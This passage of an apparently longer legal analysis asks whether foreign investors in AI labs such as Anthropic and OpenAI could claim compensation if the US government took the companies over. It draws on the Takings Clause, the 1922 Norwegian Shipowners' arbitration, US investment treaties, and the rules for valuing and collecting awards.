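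The other main foreign holders are state-owned. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, is one of Anthropic's largest investors and planned to keep its stake after the public offering, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The Emirati fund MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Singapore's state holding company Temasek also joined Anthropic's funding round in February 2026. MGX and QIA have also invested in xAI, and MGX has invested in OpenAI. Reliable figures for the size of the four funds' stakes are hard to find.

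### Suing in American courts

The Takings Clause protects foreigners as well as Americans. In August 1917 the United States requisitioned contracts under which a New York shipyard was building two vessels for a Russian company. Officials later valued the contracts at about $1.4 million, and the company sued for $4 million. The Court of Claims dismissed the case because the United States had not recognized the Soviet government.

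The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931). Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the Fifth Amendment protects an "alien friend", meaning a foreigner whose country is not at war with the United States. The U.S. government must pay such an owner even if the owner's country confiscates American property.

The Court of Claims had relied on a reciprocity rule, which is now 28 U.S.C. 2502. That section, *Aliens' privilege to sue* (2019), lets foreigners sue in the Court of Federal Claims if their government lets Americans sue it in its own courts. Hughes did not apply the rule because the 1917 requisition law gave owners a separate right to sue. If Congress included a similar right in a law taking over an AI company, foreign shareholders could probably avoid the rule too.

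Foreign investors subject to the reciprocity requirement must show that their home country lets Americans sue it in its own courts, which is usually not difficult. In *United States v. O'Keefe* (1870), the Supreme Court accepted a British procedure for suing the Crown, although it formally required the Crown's permission. In *Ferreiro v. United States*, the Federal Circuit revived a case because the trial court had not fully assessed whether the claimants met the requirement. Japan and Singapore let foreigners sue the state, so SoftBank, GIC and Temasek should qualify. MGX and QIA would need evidence that Emirati and Qatari law does the same.

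The government might also argue that shares owned by a foreign state are not "private property". This argument is fairly weak because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Takings Clause covers land owned by American cities and states. A better argument is that the reciprocity rule mentions only a foreign government's "citizens or subjects", not the government itself. GIC and Temasek could answer that they are companies separate from the state, but QIA is a government body and would find that harder to argue.

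In wartime, enemy investors would lose any right to just compensation. In *Silesian-American Corp. v. Clark* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government take over shares in an American company during wartime, but said that friendly foreigners with an interest in them still had that right. After the First World War, the government sold thousands of seized German chemical patents to an American foundation for about $270,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926.

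Shareholders from a political rival, such as China, would still be alien friends in peacetime. However, the President could freeze their assets in a declared emergency, and courts seldom treat a freeze as a taking.

### The Norwegian shipowners

Norwegian shipowners lost contracts in the same 1917 requisition. Their case is the closest international precedent for a foreign investor's claim over an AI company, because the United States took unfinished ships from a strategic industry and promised just compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

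Norwegians had been ordering ships from American yards since July 1915. On August 3, 1917, four months after the United States entered the First World War, the government-owned Emergency Fleet Corporation requisitioned the large ships under construction in American yards. Norway sent a mission led by the polar explorer Fridtjof Nansen to Washington. On October 6, the head of the US Shipping Board told him that the government would keep the ships but compensate their owners.

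Norway and the United States could not agree on a price. According to *The Norwegian Minister (Bryn) to the Secretary of State*, Norway asked for $15.6 million in December 1919 and had received no reply more than six months later. In 1921 the two governments agreed to send 15 claims to three arbitrators at The Hague: an American, a Norwegian and a Swiss lawyer.

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (1922), the United States argued that it had taken only "physical property", meaning the unfinished ships and their materials. On this view, the government did not have to pay for the loss of the contracts because that loss was merely a consequence of the requisition. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument against Omnia a year later.

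The tribunal rejected the argument. The Fleet Corporation had told the yards to finish the ships under the existing contracts and had paid only the installments still due, so it had kept the benefit of almost $2.5 million that the Norwegians had already paid. The tribunal concluded that the Corporation had put itself in the buyers' place and taken their contracts. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Brooks-Scanlon* in 1924, so this part of the award fits American law well.

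The tribunal said it was awarding fair market value, but it refused to base that value on wartime speculation. Some claimants had bought their contracts from other Norwegians at inflated prices, and the tribunal did not automatically reimburse the prices they had paid. It also gave little weight to ship prices that governments had held down. It listed the factors it had considered, such as how complete each ship was, but showed no calculations.

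| Claim | American offer | Norway's claim, before interest | Award, including five years' interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship due for delivery in December 1917 | $1,184,700 | $2,478,960 | $2,890,000 |
| A ship the yard never began | $22,260 | $415,875 | $205,000 |
| All 15 claims | $2,679,220 | $13,223,185 | $11,995,000 |

The tribunal also held that the United States should have returned the ships by July 1919, because the emergency had ended. This is the weakest part of the award. Secretary of State Hughes objected that the government could keep property for public use as long as it paid. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Harding*, he called the award "confused, poorly reasoned". The American arbitrator had refused to attend the award's announcement.

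Hughes nevertheless advised President Harding to pay. He thought that refusing would damage the country's reputation and that a new arbitration might consider an old treaty that barred the United States from seizing Norwegian property. The United States paid $12,239,652 in 1923 but refused to accept the award as a precedent, according to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Norway replied in *The Norwegian Chargé (Steen) to the Secretary of State* that later tribunals would decide for themselves whether to treat it as one.

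The award would be most useful to an investor whose contract the government took over. Suppose a foreign fund had paid the example lab $2 billion for computing capacity in a data center under construction, and federal officials finished the building and kept the capacity. The fund could argue that the government had taken its contract. A shareholder would rely on the award mainly for its approach to valuation.

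### Treaties with Singapore, Japan and the Gulf states

The Norwegians' case reached arbitration only because both governments agreed to it afterwards. Some modern treaties give that consent in advance.

| Investor | Main treaty | Who can bring an international claim |
|---|---|---|
| GIC and Temasek | 2003 free trade agreement with Singapore | The investor |
| SoftBank | 1953 friendship treaty with Japan | Japan's government |
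| MGX | No investment treaty | The Emirati government, if the United States agrees |
| QIA | No investment treaty | Qatar's government, if the United States agrees |

The investment chapter of the US agreement with Singapore, which appears in UNCTAD's *Chapter 15*, protects shares and covers state-owned investors. An investor can start arbitration six months after the events in dispute if it has given 90 days' notice. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides normally agree on the third.

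The investor must file within three years of learning of the breach and the loss, half the time the Tucker Act allows. It must also give up its right to seek damages in court over the same government measure. GIC would therefore have to choose between arbitration and the Court of Federal Claims. The arbitrators could not order the government to stop the seizure.

A Gulf fund could not gain these rights just by setting up a shell company in Singapore, because the United States can deny the chapter's benefits to a foreign-owned company that has no substantial business in Singapore.

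**Japan.** The 1953 treaty requires prompt payment of just compensation, but it does not let SoftBank start arbitration. Japan would have to take up the claim and, if diplomacy failed, go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). SoftBank would normally have to try the American courts first. Japan might decide that its alliance with the United States mattered more than one company's loss.

The United States brought a similar case for the manufacturer Raytheon after an Italian mayor requisitioned its factory in Sicily in 1968. The ICJ rejected the claim in 1989, largely because the business was already failing. SoftBank would have a stronger case if OpenAI were solvent, but it could also wait decades for a ruling.

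The United States has no investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates or Qatar. Customary international law still requires compensation for foreign owners, but neither government could sue the United States or take it to arbitration over that compensation without American consent. MGX and QIA would therefore depend mainly on the Court of Federal Claims.

### Minority stakes

None of these investors controls a lab, which matters if the government takes the lab's assets instead of its shares. Suppose a Singaporean fund owns 20 million shares in the example lab. If the government gave the lab's weights to a rival and the share price fell from $500 to $300, the fund would lose $4 billion. In the Court of Federal Claims, the claim for that loss would probably belong to the lab.

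The Singapore agreement lets an investor claim for its own losses, and for a company's losses only if it owns or controls the company. Arbitrators have often allowed minority shareholders to claim for a fall in the value of their shares, but the United States has argued that such losses belong to the company. The fund would also have to show that a 40% fall amounted to expropriation. In *GAMI v. Mexico* (2004), a tribunal heard a claim from an American investor that owned about 14% of a Mexican sugar company whose mills the government had seized. The investor lost, partly because it had not proved that the seizure destroyed the value of its shares.

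Customary international law would also make it hard for Japan to claim on behalf of SoftBank, a Japanese shareholder in OpenAI, if the United States took OpenAI's assets. In the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970), the ICJ did not let Belgium claim for Belgian shareholders when Spain had harmed a Canadian company, because only Canada could bring the company's claim. OpenAI is American, so no foreign government could bring its claim against the United States. Japan's claim would be much stronger if the United States took SoftBank's shares directly.

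### National security exceptions

The government would almost certainly justify a takeover on national security grounds. The Singapore agreement permits measures that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security, and the United States has long argued that such clauses let it decide for itself what is necessary. If the arbitrators agreed, GIC could lose its whole treaty claim. The Japanese treaty gives the government less discretion because it refers only to measures that are "necessary". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that it could review a claim of necessity under similar wording.

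Investors could reply that national security might require a seizure but does not require the government to withhold payment. That argument is sensible, but a tribunal might not accept it. After India canceled a satellite company's rights to radio spectrum, a tribunal held in 2016 that a security exception excused the cancellation for about 60% of the spectrum, which India had reserved largely for military needs, so India was liable only for the rest.

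If the government took GIC's shares, GIC would probably do better in the Court of Federal Claims than under the treaty, because the Takings Clause has no general national security exception. GIC should not give up its right to sue there until it knows whether the United States will rely on the treaty's exception.

### Prompt, adequate and effective payment

In 1938 Secretary of State Cordell Hull demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation for American property that Mexico had taken. The Singapore agreement uses the same formula.

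- **Prompt** means without delay. American law is more forgiving about delay.
- **Adequate** means fair market value immediately before the expropriation, excluding any change caused by news of it. This is close to the American rule.
- **Effective** means that the owner can use the money and move it abroad. Shares in the seized lab would be unlikely to qualify.

The agreement also requires interest at a commercially reasonable rate. If a tribunal awarded the Singaporean fund $10 billion for its shares plus 7% interest compounded annually, the fund would receive about $15 billion after six years, compared with $13.4 billion at 5%.

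Tribunals disagree about how to value businesses that have not yet made a profit. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), an American company claimed about $90 million for a landfill that had never opened, based on its expected profits. The tribunal awarded about $16.7 million, based mainly on what the company had invested. But in 2019 another tribunal used a cash-flow forecast to value an unbuilt copper and gold mine, and ordered Pakistan to pay more than $4 billion in damages, before interest.

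If a tribunal awarded SoftBank only the money it had invested, as in *Metalclad*, SoftBank would receive $64.6 billion for a stake it values at $99.6 billion. A tribunal should not do this if recent sales show what other investors would pay. The *Metalclad* approach is a greater threat to investors in a private lab with no profits and no recent funding round.

International law could also produce a higher award than American law if the expropriation was unlawful. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), a tribunal valued investors' rights in Budapest's airport as of the date of the award because the rights had gained value since Hungary took them. Foreign investors in an AI developer could make the same argument if the company's value rose sharply after an unlawful seizure.

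### Collecting an award

A federal statute requires district courts to enforce awards made under the ICSID Convention, a World Bank treaty on investment disputes, as if they were final judgments of a state court. But an investor cannot collect by seizing federal buildings or bank accounts. The Treasury would have to agree that the Judgment Fund covered the award, or Congress would have to provide the money, as it did for Norway.

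The investor could also try to seize American government assets abroad. Other countries can enforce an ICSID award, but they generally protect embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves from seizure. The investor would be unlikely to find $10 billion of other federal property there.

An ICJ judgment would be even harder to enforce. After losing to Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that ICJ judgments are not automatically binding in American courts.

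Diplomatic pressure might be more effective. American investors have brought more treaty arbitrations than investors from any other country, and foreign governments would have less reason to pay awards to Americans if the United States ignored an award against it.
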